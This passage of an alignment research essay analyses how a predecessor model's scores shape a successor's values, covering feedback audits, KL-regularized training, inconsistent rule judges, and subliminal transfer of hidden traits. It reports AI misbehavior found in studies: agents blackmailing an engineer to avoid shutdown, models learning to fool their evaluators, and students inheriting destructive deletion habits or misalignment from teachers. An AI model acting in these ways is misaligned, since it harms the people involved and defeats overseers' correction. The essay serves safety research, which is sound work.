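The flaw settles at ε / (1 − ρ(1 − h)) as long as ρ(1 − h) is below 1. An audit that removes only a fifth of the flaw each time can therefore stop it from growing, even if the audit never eliminates it. But the second row grows only in a straight line, and the first stays bounded with no audit at all because each successor loses a tenth of what it might have inherited. (In reality, b cannot exceed 100%, so the formula must eventually fail in the rows that grow without limit.)

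The argument for human feedback depends on people being able to recognize the flaw. An audit removes nothing if the flaw leaves no visible sign or if the auditors share it. Auditors who enjoy flattery could even add to ε. h therefore differs for each flaw, so a developer who finds that audits catch factual errors cannot assume that they also catch sycophancy.

No experiment has measured these quantities over many real generations. The closest comparison comes from models that train on their own judgments of their answers for several rounds. In Self-Rewarding Language Models (Yuan et al., 2024), one model writes several answers to each prompt, scores them, and trains on pairs of its highest- and lowest-scoring answers. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes later versions, including Meta-Rewarding, in which the model also compares its own judgments and trains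 to judge better. Many of these methods still begin with human-written prompts or some human supervision, so their results don't show what would happen without people.

So far, training on model-generated feedback has not caused steady decline, but its benefits have limits. *Self-Improving VLM Judges Without Human Annotations* (2025) trained an 11-billion-parameter judge of images and text for four rounds. Its scores rose by an average of 10% in the first round and about 3% in each later one. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) found that letting a model evaluate itself during training did not noticeably harm the results, but that models could learn to fool their evaluators. Even a small amount of training on known answers kept this under control. *GRAM-R²* (2025) warns that errors in a model's own labels can spread over successive rounds, so it filters out unreliable labels.

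*RLTHF* (Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) compared repeated training with and without human labels. It started with GPT-4o's preference labels for HH-RLHF and trained a reward model for five rounds, each time using the latest reward model to choose better training data. Accuracy went from 75.0% to 75.7% without human labels, but reached 87.7% with human labels on selected pairs. In the formula's terms, the error rate without human labels stayed near 25%, as it would if each model inherited all of the previous one's errors and added almost none. With human labels, about 13% of the remaining errors disappeared in each round.

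These rounds trained one kind of model on one task. A real successor has its own pretraining, which could dilute its predecessor's errors or add new ones. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) studies a form of self-training that can't bring in outside information, because the reward is the probability the model already assigns to its answer. Such training makes a model more confident in the answers it already favors, whether they are right or wrong.

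### Where to spend human effort

Developers can combine human labels with the predecessor's verdicts. Xu and colleagues, for example, concentrate human labels on the pairs that a model probably got wrong. GPT-4o labels the pairs first, and a reward model trained on those labels then scores both answers in each pair. If the reward model strongly agrees with GPT-4o's label, the label is probably right. If it strongly disagrees, the method reverses the label automatically. People label the pairs where it disagrees less strongly. The next round of training gives the human labels extra weight and leaves out many doubtful labels.

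With human labels for 6% of HH-RLHF, this method raised accuracy from 74.7% to 89.6%. The researchers then trained models on the resulting preferences and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet compare their answers with those of the starting model. Models trained with this method won 58.1% of comparisons, against 49.2% with GPT-4o's labels alone, 52.5% when the same amount of human effort went to random pairs, and 55.7% with human labels throughout. The labels treated as correct come from a dataset in which people somewhat favored agreeable answers, so the method could restore that bias along with better judgment. Accuracy near 90% is also far above the rate at which people usually agree on preferences, which suggests that the reference labels were unusually consistent.

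Liu and colleagues used human labels to guide model labels on a much larger scale. Over eight rounds, they compared a reward model's choices with human verdicts and looked for new pairs similar to those it got wrong. They then showed language models similar human-labeled examples and had them label the new pairs. They retrieved eight similar pairs for each pair the reward model got wrong, but only one for each it got right with 90% confidence. Afterward, they used the reward models to filter a much larger collection automatically, leaving 26 million pairs for training. Their 8-billion-parameter reward model outperformed all existing open ones on seven benchmarks.

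Disagreement between model judges is another way to find difficult cases. For *CropReward* (2026), a study of how people like photographs cropped, five models voted on each pair of images. A pair went to two people if the vote was unanimous and up to six if it was split, and people gave all the final labels without seeing the votes. In *Don't Count the Edits, Judge by the Outcome Alone* (2026), a paper on grammar correction, models' labels matched the human consensus 77.4% of the time when three judges were unanimous and 57.9% when they were split.

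But sending only disputed cases to people would miss the errors that models share, and Mukherjee and colleagues show that these can be substantial. Even the unanimous grammar labels were wrong by the human standard more than a fifth of the time. Developers should also audit a random sample of the cases on which all judges agree. If a flaw affects 1% of those verdicts, a sample of about 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one affected verdict, though the auditor still has to recognize the flaw.

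Developers can also use audits to correct the predecessor without retraining it. Kleinkop and colleagues repeatedly compared a judge's scores with human ratings of customer-service conversations and used the differences to rewrite the judge's instructions. This restored performance after the researchers deliberately changed the mix of cases. No method or schedule worked best in every setting, and the researchers assumed that human ratings were available immediately for every case, which would rarely be true in practice.

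People can have the most influence by reviewing the principles, because one sentence may affect every verdict. A reviewer who read the social harmony rubric before training could have removed the line about avoiding corrections. For the spreadsheet email, a reviewer might notice that "support the user" favors blaming the software, and add that support must not involve misleading the client. The developer could then have people compare a few dozen of the predecessor's verdicts under the old and new wording before using either to train the successor.

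## How faithfully scores carry the predecessor's values

Even if people have checked the predecessor's verdicts and found them sound, a successor trained on those verdicts could still behave quite differently from the predecessor, because a judge can only score answers the successor writes. The result therefore depends on how often the successor gives good answers before the judging begins, and we can calculate this dependence exactly for the usual training objective.

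### What a score can change

For a single prompt, the objective of expected reward minus a KL penalty is

J(p) = Σ p(y) · r(y) − β · Σ p(y) · log[p(y) / p₀(y)]

Here p(y) is the probability that the successor gives answer y, p₀(y) is that probability before reinforcement learning, r(y) is the judge's score, and β is the strength of the penalty. Each score r(y) equals β times the logarithm of e^(r(y)/β), so the two sums combine into one:

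J(p) = −β · Σ p(y) · log[p(y) / (p₀(y) · e^(r(y)/β))]

The terms p₀(y) · e^(r(y)/β) don't add up to one. Dividing each by their total, Z, turns them into a set of probabilities:

p₁(y) = p₀(y) · e^(r(y)/β) / Z

Substituting p₁ into the objective gives

J(p) = β · log Z − β · KL(p ‖ p₁)

Training cannot change Z. The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when p equals p₁, so the best policy is p₁. It gives each answer a probability proportional to its old probability times e^(score/β).

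For the spreadsheet request, suppose the successor starts with three possible answers and the predecessor scores them 0, 1 and 2. The last column shows a successor that copies the predecessor instead of learning from its scores.

| Answer | Score | At the start | Judging, β = 0.5 | Judging, β = 0.25 | Copying |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blames the software | 0 | 90% | 42.6% | 2.5% | 1% |
| Only refuses | 1 | 9% | 31.5% | 13.8% | 9% |
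| Refuses and drafts an honest email | 2 | 1% | 25.9% | 83.7% | 90% |

With β at 0.5, the honest draft's probability relative to the email that blames the software rises by a factor of about 55. The dishonest email is still the most common answer, even though the predecessor gave it the lowest score. Halving β squares the factor, to about 2,981, and the honest draft then becomes the most common answer by far.

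If the predecessor drafts an honest email 90% of the time, a successor that copies it perfectly will do so too, whatever its starting rate. Training the successor on the predecessor's scores could also reach 90% in this example, with β at about 0.22, but that result depends on the starting rate. If the successor had initially written the honest draft one time in a million, the same β would leave the rate below 0.1%.

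Training can also reward an answer only if the successor writes it. If the successor writes eight answers per prompt, an answer with a 1% chance appears in about 8% of these groups of eight, and one with a one-in-a-million chance appears in about one group in 125,000. A language model gives nearly every text some tiny probability, so almost any answer could appear, but in practice judging selects among behaviors that the successor already shows.

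This is why a supervised start helps. Suppose the developer fine-tunes the successor on a few examples, as in the first stage of Constitutional AI, and the honest draft rises to 20% of outputs, with the plain refusal at 10% and the dishonest email at 70%. The honest draft then appears in 83% of groups of eight, and training on the same scores with β at 0.5 raises its share to 88%, compared with 26% without the supervised start.

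The formula also gives the speed at which a trait spreads. If a share t of the successor's answers have the trait, then as 1/β increases, that share grows at the rate

t · (1 − t) · (average score with the trait − average score without it)

The factor t(1 − t) is about 0.01 for a trait in 1% of answers and 0.16 for one in 20%, so the common trait initially spreads 16 times as fast for the same gap in scores. The gap also depends on whatever other traits occur with it. If the judge favors honesty and honest drafts tend to be long, long drafts will become more common even if the judge is indifferent to length. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a formal framework for measuring such pressures in real training runs.

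### Agreeing with a judge and behaving like it

Rearranging the solution expresses the score in terms of the change in probability:

r(y) = β · log[p₁(y) / p₀(y)] + β · log Z

*Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) explains that DPO relies on this form. A developer can therefore infer a successor's preferences from how far training changed each answer's probability. But a successor can learn its predecessor's scores perfectly and still act on them much less often than another successor that learned the same scores. In the spreadsheet example, the successor with the supervised start and the one without it learned the same preferences, with a one-point gap between each answer and the next, yet one blames the software in 6% of cases and the other in 43%.

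The predecessor can also act against the values it applies as a judge. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes a test with a fictional scenario in which an AI agent learns that an engineer plans to shut it down and is having an affair. Models that chose blackmail often noted the objection first. One wrote that using the affair as leverage "could be considered blackmail", then decided that its main goal mattered more. Such a model might well mark down blackmail in another model's answer.

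Conversely, a predecessor may be scrupulously honest in its own emails but forgive dishonesty in a well-written email by someone else. Testing its behavior would not reveal this, so a developer has to test its verdicts separately. Anthropic's experience suggests that the same fault can also affect both conduct and verdicts. When Kutasov and colleagues used a preference model to select good responses to dilemmas of this kind, it did worse than a language model given instructions about what to look for. They believe the preference model, like Claude at the time, had a poor sense of how an AI should behave in such situations.

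### One rule or the whole constitution

A judge's verdict also depends on how many rules it applies at once. In *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*, Liao, Nadeem and colleagues (2026) gave six judges 500 conversations and a simplified, 57-rule version of OpenAI's published rules for its models. The judges were Olmo-3-32B-Think, Gemma-4-31B, GPT-OSS-120B, Muse-Glimmer-30B, GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5. For every conversation, each judge answered "yes", "no" or "unsure" to whether the assistant had broken any rules, first considering one rule at a time and then all of them together.

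If breaking one rule counts as breaking the set, judging the rules separately should give the same verdict as judging them together. The two procedures disagreed in roughly 10–30% of conversations with two rules and 40–80% with all 57, depending on the judge. Seeing the full set significantly changed the violation rate for 65–79% of the rules, depending on the judge, and nearly all these changes were toward leniency.

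A parent asked whether melatonin was safe for a 10-year-old and wanted a plain answer without a lecture about doctors. The assistant gave a dose and said it would probably try the drug for a few weeks. Claude Haiku 5.5 judged that this broke the rule against giving regulated advice when given only that rule, but found no violation when given all 57. In another case, a user who felt "a bit buzzed" asked about taking over from a drunker driver, and the assistant urged them to do it. Liao and colleagues report that GPT-OSS-120B judged that this encouraged illegal behavior when given only the relevant rule, but called the same advice safe when given the full set.

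The judges read individual rules more leniently because of the rules around them. When they had to list a verdict for each rule before giving an overall one, the overall verdict almost always followed from the list, so they had not simply lost count.

The study has no correct answers to compare the verdicts with, so a lenient verdict isn't necessarily a mistake. Some of the largest changes were on rules such as "Be concise and conversational", which a long answer can technically break while giving the user what they need. But all six judges also became more lenient about a rule that matters for safety, which forbids a model from pursuing objectives other than those it was given. Some of the growth with the size of the set occurs because more rules give a judge's readings more chances to differ. If a judge's two readings of each rule differed in 2% of conversations, independently of the other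 rules, at least one rule would differ in 4% of conversations with two rules and 68% with 57.

The formula depends only on the ratio of score to β. If giving the judge the whole constitution halved the gaps between its scores, the effect would be the same as doubling β, which in the spreadsheet example cuts the honest draft's share from 83.7% to 25.9%. Two developers with the same predecessor and the same constitution could therefore train noticeably different successors if one drew a single principle for each comparison, as in Constitutional AI, and the other presented the full text. Liao and colleagues did not train any models on these verdicts, so the size of the effect in practice is unknown.

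The researchers tested several ways to reduce the inconsistency between a judge's verdicts on the whole set of rules and its rule-by-rule verdicts. Having the judge go through every rule reduced the inconsistency for Olmo, GPT-OSS and GPT-5.6 Luna but increased it for Muse-Glimmer and Claude Haiku 5.5. Stating which rules outrank others also reduced it for three judges and increased it for the same two. Training was more effective. The researchers used GRPO to reward Gemma for whole-set verdicts that matched its rule-by-rule verdicts, and inconsistency on new conversations fell from 70.9% to 37.5%. They could equally have trained the rule-by-rule verdicts to match the whole-set ones, so a developer has to decide which kind of verdict reflects the intended meaning of the rules.

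Rewriting the rules also helped, without any change to the judge. The two best model-written revisions added explicit exemptions and an order of priority. They made Gemma consistent in 18% and 21% of conversations where it had been inconsistent, and inconsistent in 4% where it had been consistent.

### The stage of training that sets values

If judging mostly selects among existing behaviors, the training before it should influence a successor's values more than the judging does. Bhatia and colleagues tested this by training four base models from the Llama 3 and Qwen3 families, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, through both stages and saving copies along the way. Each copy answered 550 questions on 11 topics, such as whether a country should stop immigration, and GPT-4o classified the answers as supporting, neutral or opposed. The researchers treated a model's average stance on a topic as its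 value.

Supervised fine-tuning changed these stances early and sometimes greatly. After training on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with an OpenAI chatbot, the 3-billion-parameter Llama model gave neutral answers on immigration 38 percentage points more often, and most of the shift came in the first tenth of training. After training on Alpaca, a set of model-written instructions and answers, the same model gave neutral answers only slightly more often, but it gave answers supporting immigration 15 points more often. Both shifts matched the training data, since about 72% of the relevant WildChat examples were neutral and 67% of those in Alpaca were supportive. Developers normally use such data to teach models to follow instructions, but here it also changed the stances the models expressed.

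The researchers then trained the models on two standard preference datasets using DPO, a related method called SimPO, and PPO. PPO is the closest to training with a judge, because the model writes answers and a reward model scores them. The researchers describe the changes as minimal. That is fair for abortion, where support rose by 5 to 11 points on one dataset, but less so for climate change, where support rose by 20 points with PPO and 27 with SimPO.

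The changes were generally small partly because the preferred and rejected answers in these datasets usually took similar positions and differed in style or length. To make the answers differ in values, Bhatia and colleagues had a larger Qwen model write a supporting and an opposing answer to each of 9,453 prompts. PPO still moved the small Llama model's support for immigration by no more than two points, whichever side the labels favored. DPO raised it by 53 points when the labels favored support, which was already common. When the labels favored opposition, which had been rare, DPO moved the model only part of the way. Weakening the KL penalty let PPO move the model further, as the formula predicts.

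A predecessor's verdicts can favor honesty only if the drafts it compares differ in honesty. If both of the successor's draft emails falsely blame the software, the predecessor can only choose the better-written one. A developer could get pairs that do differ by sampling more drafts or by asking some versions of the successor to be more candid.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team found a similar pattern in much larger models. It gave pretrained versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash only supervised fine-tuning and compared them with the finished models, which had also had later training such as reinforcement learning. The two versions scored similarly on tests of harmful responses, unnecessary refusals, ethical dilemmas and cheating at programming tasks. The team limits this conclusion to Gemini and expects it may change in future versions. It also reports that removing bad examples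 from the fine-tuning data often works surprisingly poorly, so supervised fine-tuning can pass on the faults of the model that wrote the data along with its good conduct.

Supervised training also disturbs more of what a model has already learned. In *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment*, Elcock, Shen and colleagues (2026) took four small models that their developers had already aligned and trained them further on mathematics or programming. They then measured 15 kinds of behavior, including truthfulness, flattery, refusal of harmful requests and acceptance of shutdown.

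| Measure | Supervised fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Average change in conduct | 4.96 points | 1.53 points |
| Results shifted beyond a 5-point margin | 18 of 60 | 3 of 60 |
| Results equivalent within that margin | 32 of 60 | 47 of 60 |

The changes under supervised training were improvements about as often as declines. In a separate test on two of the models, adding a KL penalty to supervised training reduced the average change from 4.68 to 2.29 points, but the penalty limited improvements as well as declines. The reward in the reinforcement learning came from an automatic check of whether the answer or program was correct, and no judge scored conduct. The results therefore show how much each method disturbs conduct as a side effect, not how well it can teach conduct. They support using supervised training first, to give the successor the predecessor's conduct,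 and then reinforcement learning to improve its skills.

A direct comparison on ethics appears to favor supervised training over AI feedback even more strongly. In *Training Ethical Language Models via Reinforcement Learning from AI Feedback*, Duarte-Vasquez, Thapa and colleagues (2026) used ETHICS, a set of moral scenarios with human labels. They fine-tuned Flan-T5-XL, a small and fairly old model, on 3,000 scenarios and then applied reinforcement learning. In one version, they trained a reward model on Gemini 1.5 Pro's preferences. In the other, GPT-OSS scored the answers directly. The table shows how often the model's moral choice matched the human label.

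| Ethical framework | Before training | Supervised fine-tuning | Reward model's scores | Direct scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commonsense morality | 52.0% | 62.7% | 52.3% | 51.3% |
| Virtue ethics | 55.5% | 78.6% | 56.4% | 56.6% |
| Utilitarianism | 33.3% | 96.9% | 32.2% | 33.6% |
| Deontology | 51.2% | 48.5% | 51.9% | 51.4% |
| Justice | 57.9% | 61.5% | 59.5% | 57.0% |

Reinforcement learning erased nearly all the gains from fine-tuning. The 96.9% is probably too high, because the position of the answers in the utilitarian scenarios revealed some of the labels. Duarte-Vasquez and colleagues suggest that the reward models required better reasoning than such a small model could produce, and that it fell back on generic text. They found that the judges gave even good answers only 0 to 0.3 out of 1. Only the differences between scores affect training, so low scores are harmless unless a generic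 answer scores as well as a good one.

The reward models may also have been worse than they looked. Their reported accuracy ranges from 64% to 94%, but for justice and virtue ethics the figures count how often the reward model preferred the answer labeled worse. The researchers reversed the count because those answers were more detailed. By the original labels, the justice reward model was right only about 6% of the time. Supervised training used the same kind of human labels as the test, whereas the judges rewarded persuasive explanations. The study is a good warning that a judge can look accurate and still undo a successor's training, but it is weak evidence that a successor cannot learn ethics from a judge.

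### Reasons and unfamiliar cases

The reasons a successor learns seem to matter as much as the training method in situations outside the training data. Kutasov and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4 on fictional dilemmas in which an agent could pursue its goal through blackmail, sabotage or framing someone for a crime. The table shows how often it misbehaved after fine-tuning on different data.

| Fine-tuning data | Size | Misbehavior |
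|---|---|---|
| None | None | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, keeping responses that a judge approved | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, with responses that discuss ethics | About 29 million tokens | About 3% |
| More of the same | About 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| Advice to users about their own dilemmas | 3 million tokens | About 1% |
| Advice without a final rewrite | Not reported | 19% |

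The first set of training data relied on something close to a judge's verdict. Claude responded to thousands of dilemmas much like those in the test, and a model kept only the responses that resisted temptation. Every example showed the right behavior, but many ignored the tempting option without explaining why it was wrong. For the next set, the researchers told Claude to think carefully about honesty, rules and human authority, then removed those instructions before training. These responses showed the same right actions but also gave reasons for them, and training on them worked much better.

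In the advice data, the user faces the dilemma and Claude only gives advice. Training on this data worked about as well as training on the largest set of dilemmas, with one twenty-eighth as much text. The model trained on it also did best on a broader audit of misbehavior. Training on cases like the test did less to improve behavior elsewhere. Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose training included such cases, had a blackmail rate near zero but misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5.

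The most important step in producing the advice was the last, in which Claude reread each conversation beside the relevant part of its constitution and rewrote its response. Without this rewrite, the misbehavior rate was 19%. Claude Sonnet 4 was both the writer and the model in training, so a model that misbehaved in more than a fifth of the dilemmas could write the examples that nearly eliminated the problem. This is encouraging for using a predecessor whose own conduct is imperfect. However, Sonnet 4 acted as a critic and its text went into training, which provides more information than a score.

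The same approach can include judging, since Kutasov and colleagues report similar effects from using these prompts in reinforcement learning with suitable rewards, though they give no figures. They also trained a model on documents about Claude's constitution and stories about admirable AIs, which cut its blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. In a smaller model, they found that such gains lasted through later reinforcement learning on harmlessness. Adding unused tools and more varied instructions to that kind of training made behavior improve slightly faster. These results suggest that a predecessor acting as judge should score the explanation as well as the action, across many kinds of task. The risk is that the successor learns to write explanations just to earn high scores from the judge.

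Google DeepMind has reported a similar success with Gemini 3 Flash. After training on documents that described its traits and then on conversations that displayed them, the model showed those traits in unfamiliar settings too. But seven months after *Teaching Claude Why*, Lindsey (2026) gave a less hopeful account of Anthropic's wider experience in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writing that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character have often changed its behavior only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the results in *Teaching Claude Why*, because Kutasov and colleagues chose their best methods after trying many and measured them on a limited set of tests.

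*Training for Alignment* (Gao and Wolitzky, 2026) uses an economic model to offer one explanation of why training sometimes carries over to untrained situations and sometimes does not. In the model, a trainer can tell an agent how to act in some situations but not in others. The agent follows its training where it applies, and its preferences shift partway toward ones that would explain that behavior. Because the shift is only partial, the trainer does best by asking for more than it wants in the trained situations. For example, a developer who wanted ordinary candor might reward the successor for admitting even trivial errors unprompted. A predecessor that scores answers by its own standard would not exaggerate in this way unless the developer told it to.

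The benefit depends on what the trainer knows about the agent's possible preferences. If any pattern of preferences is possible, good behavior in the trained situations provides no useful evidence about behavior in other situations, so the trainer should choose the situations where correct behavior matters most.

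## Whether hidden traits travel through a judge's scores

A successor trained on its predecessor's scores should avoid some flaws that it would copy by imitating the predecessor's text, such as padding that the predecessor writes but does not reward. This assumes that a flaw is visible either in the text or in what the predecessor openly rewards, but subliminal learning can transfer a trait that is visible in neither. Researchers discovered subliminal learning in models trained to imitate other models' text, and three studies from 2026 test whether it also happens when one model only scores what another writes.

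### Hidden traits in copied text

Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, showed that a student model can pick up a teacher's trait, such as a love of owls, from number sequences the teacher wrote. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the experiment. They told a teacher to love cats and asked it to continue lists such as "378, 232, 489, 550". They kept only the answers made up entirely of numbers, trained a student on 10,000 of them, and asked it for its favorite animal. The student often named cats more than it had before training. Misaligned behavior can pass between models in the same way.

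The effect depends heavily on the two models' starting weights. According to Anthropic's summary of the original research, students did not reliably pick up the teacher's favorite animal when their base model differed from the teacher's. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o did pass traits to each other, probably because OpenAI trained both from the same saved model.

A simplified version of the theory shows why related weights matter. Suppose the student starts with parameters θ₀ and the teacher's parameters differ from these by a small change d. On any prompt, the two models' outputs then differ by about Jd, where the matrix J describes how outputs respond to small changes in the parameters. One training step that reduces the squared difference moves the student by

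step = η · JᵀJd

where η is the learning rate. Multiplying this step by d gives η‖Jd‖², which is never negative. Imitating the teacher on any text, even a list of numbers, therefore cannot move the student away from the teacher's parameters if the step is small enough. The argument fails for a student with unrelated weights, because the teacher is no longer a small change away.

Nief and colleagues argue that the effect is fragile. They trained students with LoRA, a method that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small added adapter. With a medium-sized adapter, the share of answers mentioning wolves rose from 8.9% to 50.4%. With the largest adapter, it was 10.3%, and the effect generally disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also largely disappeared when they tested the student with a different system prompt (the standing instruction at the start of a conversation)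 from the one used in training.

Other researchers disagree that adapter size explains the effect. A reply, *Subliminal learning happens at every rank*, reports that traits transfer with every size of adapter once the training settings are tuned. In *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026) produced the effect in Llama models that had hardly shown it, either by adding 16 tokens to the system prompt or by training only the part of the model that converts tokens into vectors. They could also identify the teacher's trait from data that had not changed the student. A hidden trait may therefore be present in a predecessor's text even if one successor does not learn it.

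According to Nature Asia, Cloud and colleagues acknowledge that favorite animals are simple traits. In *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, Dang, Xie and Younis (2026) tested a more serious one. They trained a teacher to delete files and accounts rather than archive or suspend them, then had it plan safe tasks such as listing directories. They removed every plan that mentioned deletion and trained students on the rest. The students chose a destructive action first in 35.5% of ambiguous cases, compared with 1.2% for the original model, although results from three training runs ranged from 8.8% to 59.8%.

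Part of that increase came from the format of the training data rather than the teacher's habit. When the agents could investigate before acting, this format effect disappeared, but students still destroyed something in 33.9% of episodes, compared with 6.4% for the original model.

Related weights may also matter less when the teacher writes ordinary prose. *Subliminal Learning Across Models* reports using normal-looking text to transfer positive feelings about Catholicism, New York City and Stalin between model families. A developer who trains a successor to imitate its predecessor cannot assume that a new architecture will stop hidden traits from transferring.

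### When the predecessor only grades each word

*Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (Askin, Ustaomeroglu et al., 2026) compared three ways of learning from the same misaligned teacher. Each teacher was an aligned model fine-tuned on harmful answers to one kind of request, such as medical advice. The student started from the same aligned model and trained on harmless prompts. It either imitated the teacher's answers, matched the teacher's probabilities for every possible token in those answers, or wrote its own answers and had the teacher grade each token, as in on-policy distillation. For the general prompts, the researchers removed misaligned answers from the teacher's text before training.

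The table shows how often an 8-billion-parameter Llama student then gave coherent but misaligned answers. The rate was 6.7% for the original model and 83.3% for the teachers.

| Training method | Trained on general prompts | Trained on mathematics problems |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating the teacher's text | 57.6% | 25.6% |
| On-policy distillation | 67.2% | 24.5% |
| Matching all the teacher's probabilities | 71.5% | 31.8% |

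On general prompts, training the student on grades for its own words passed on more misalignment than training it on the teacher's text. The two methods were about equal on mathematics problems, where every method passed on much less misalignment than on general prompts, even with six times as many training examples.

Grades for harmless answers must have carried the trait, because the student became just as misaligned when Askin and colleagues used another model to remove its bad answers before each update. They used this filter, which kept 80–85% of everything the student wrote, to test whether the grades had only reinforced bad answers that the student already gave occasionally.

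Another experiment varied which model wrote the text and which supplied the probabilities. When a teacher misaligned on medical tutoring did both, the student misbehaved in 52.8% of cases. When that teacher supplied probabilities for text written by a model misaligned on sports summaries, the rate was 51.7%. When the sports-summary model supplied probabilities for the medical-tutoring teacher's text, the rate was 12.8%, so the student's misbehavior depended mainly on which model supplied the probabilities.

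A teacher can pass on good behavior in the same way. When Askin and colleagues trained misaligned students with an aligned teacher, all three methods reduced misalignment to nearly the original model's level. But the students had extensive safety training before the researchers misaligned them, so alignment may have been easier to restore in them than it would be to instill in a successor fresh from pretraining, which has no earlier alignment to recover.

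These results are discouraging for on-policy distillation, but they are weaker evidence about judging. On-policy distillation is still a form of imitation, and it gives the student far more information than a judge's verdict does.

### One bit per comparison

Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels*, tested a much narrower channel. The student and the judge were separate copies of Qwen 2.5 with 7 billion parameters. The student wrote five continuations of each number sequence, and the judge scored each one as

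score = log p(numbers | "You love cats") − log p(numbers | neutral instruction)

where p is the probability that the judge would write those numbers itself. A positive score means that the instruction to love cats made the numbers more likely. The continuation with the highest score became the preferred answer and the one with the lowest score became the rejected answer. The student saw only its own numbers and a label showing which of two continuations had won.

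Magistrali and colleagues then used DPO to train one student on these labels and another on the same labels reversed. They asked both students to choose a favorite from five animals. The table shows how each student's preference for the judge's animal changed relative to a control, in the paper's units.

| Animal | Imitating a biased model's numbers | Judge's labels | Reversed labels | Gap after one round | Gap after two rounds |
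|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | +6.52 | +5.47 | −7.87 | 13.34 | 8.24 |
| Lion | +1.40 | +9.51 | −3.73 | 13.24 | 9.58 |
| Panda | +4.64 | +0.29 | −1.07 | 1.36 | 0.18 |

For cats and lions, the labels moved the student in the expected direction, and reversing them moved it the other way. Magistrali and colleagues report that the labels had a larger effect than imitation for these animals, but they measure the labels' effect as the gap between two students trained in opposite directions, and imitation's effect as a shift in one direction. Measured against the control alone, the labels had a larger effect than imitation for lions, a slightly smaller effect for cats, and almost no effect for pandas.

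The researchers also ran a second round, in which the trained students wrote new numbers for the judge to label. The results bear on whether a flaw would grow over repeated successions. With DPO, the gap shrank for all three animals. When the researchers fine-tuned students only on the preferred answers, the gap grew (from 1.22 to 1.92 for cats, for example), but it started much lower than with DPO.

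Training with a cat-loving judge should raise the preference for cats more than for other animals, but this effect was also inconsistent across animals. The researchers achieved the expected effect for cats by showing the judge only the instruction "Produce numbers" instead of the full prompt, but they still describe consistency as a challenge.

The design also makes transfer more likely. Subtracting the neutral score isolates the judge's preference for cats from everything else that affects how likely it is to write a sequence. A predecessor judging its successor would normally give one overall score, in which a hidden preference might be too weak to matter. The judge also picked which two of the five continuations to use, so its full decision carried more than the one bit in each label. There are 20 ways to choose a winner and a loser from five, which gives up to 4.3 bits.

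### Reinforcement learning on a judge's scores

In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) removed the subtraction and used a standard GRPO setup with a KL penalty. The students were Llama 3.2 (1 billion parameters) and Qwen3 (1.7 billion). Each student wrote lists of invented words or of numbers such as 4.27, in groups of eight per prompt. The judge was the student's own base model, which the researchers had either told to love an animal or fine-tuned to prefer it. It scored each list by the log-probability that it would write that list itself.

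Reinforcement learning changes a student in many ways that have nothing to do with the judge's favorite animal. Kim and Choi therefore trained students in pairs with the same starting weights and prompts but judges that preferred different animals, such as an elephant and a tiger. They measured transfer as

S = ½ · [(change in B with the elephant judge) − (change in B with the tiger judge)]

Here B is the average log-probability of "elephant" minus that of "tiger" in 40 sentences about the student's preferences.

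In one experiment with a warbler and a slug, B rose by 0.109 with the warbler judge and fell by 0.028 with the slug judge, so S was 0.068. In another, both students moved toward the lemur and away from the sloth, but the student with the sloth-loving judge moved less. This also counts as transfer, because S measures only the difference between the two judges' effects.

Kim and Choi ran 48 combinations of student, type of judge, type of list and pair of animals. They excluded two because the student broke the list-writing rules too often. They detected transfer in 17 of the other 46 at a 5% false-discovery rate, meaning about one in 20 positive results should be false. All 17 moved in the judge's direction, and some used only numbers. In the other 29, the effect may have been absent or too small to detect.

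To check that the judge's preference caused the transfer, they had both judges score every list in two of the combinations. They then trained on

reward = c + αs

where c is the average of the two scores and s is half the difference between the student's own judge and the other one. Suppose the student's judge gives a list −40 and the other gives it −42. Then c is −41 and s is 1, so the reward is −40 with α at 1 and −41 with α at 0. Setting α to 0 removes only what distinguishes the judges. The students still changed as much as before overall, but the transfer disappeared. This is strong evidence about the cause, although it comes from eight pairs of students in each combination.

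#### Emission and absorption

A hidden preference has to pass through several stages before it affects the student. The first is emission, in which the preference changes the judge's scores. Kim and Choi detected emission in 45 of the 46 combinations. Judges favored invented words that shared letters with their animal's name, and each animal was also associated with a bias toward larger or smaller numbers.

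Much of this bias came from the animal's name appearing in the judge's instructions rather than from the judge's liking for it. Replacing "love" with "hate" left the preferences for number size largely unchanged. When the researchers named both animals and varied only which one the judge liked, emission fell to a fifth or less. The experiment therefore partly tests word associations, which may differ from a predecessor's settled disposition.

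Absorption measures whether the lists that the judge favors are ones that move the student toward the judge's animal. For a small training step,

change in B ≈ η · Σ A(c) · k(c)

where A(c) is the normalized score for list c. The quantity k(c) is positive if making that list more likely also makes the student favor "elephant" over "tiger", and negative if it does the opposite. Suppose that an elephant judge gives slightly higher scores than a tiger judge to lists of large numbers. With these invented figures, its effect depends entirely on the student:

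| List | Extra score from the elephant judge | k for student 1 | k for student 2 | k for student 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very large numbers | +0.2 | +3 | +1 | −3 |
| Large numbers | +0.1 | +1 | −2 | −1 |
| Small numbers | −0.1 | −1 | −2 | +1 |
| Very small numbers | −0.2 | −3 | +1 | +3 |
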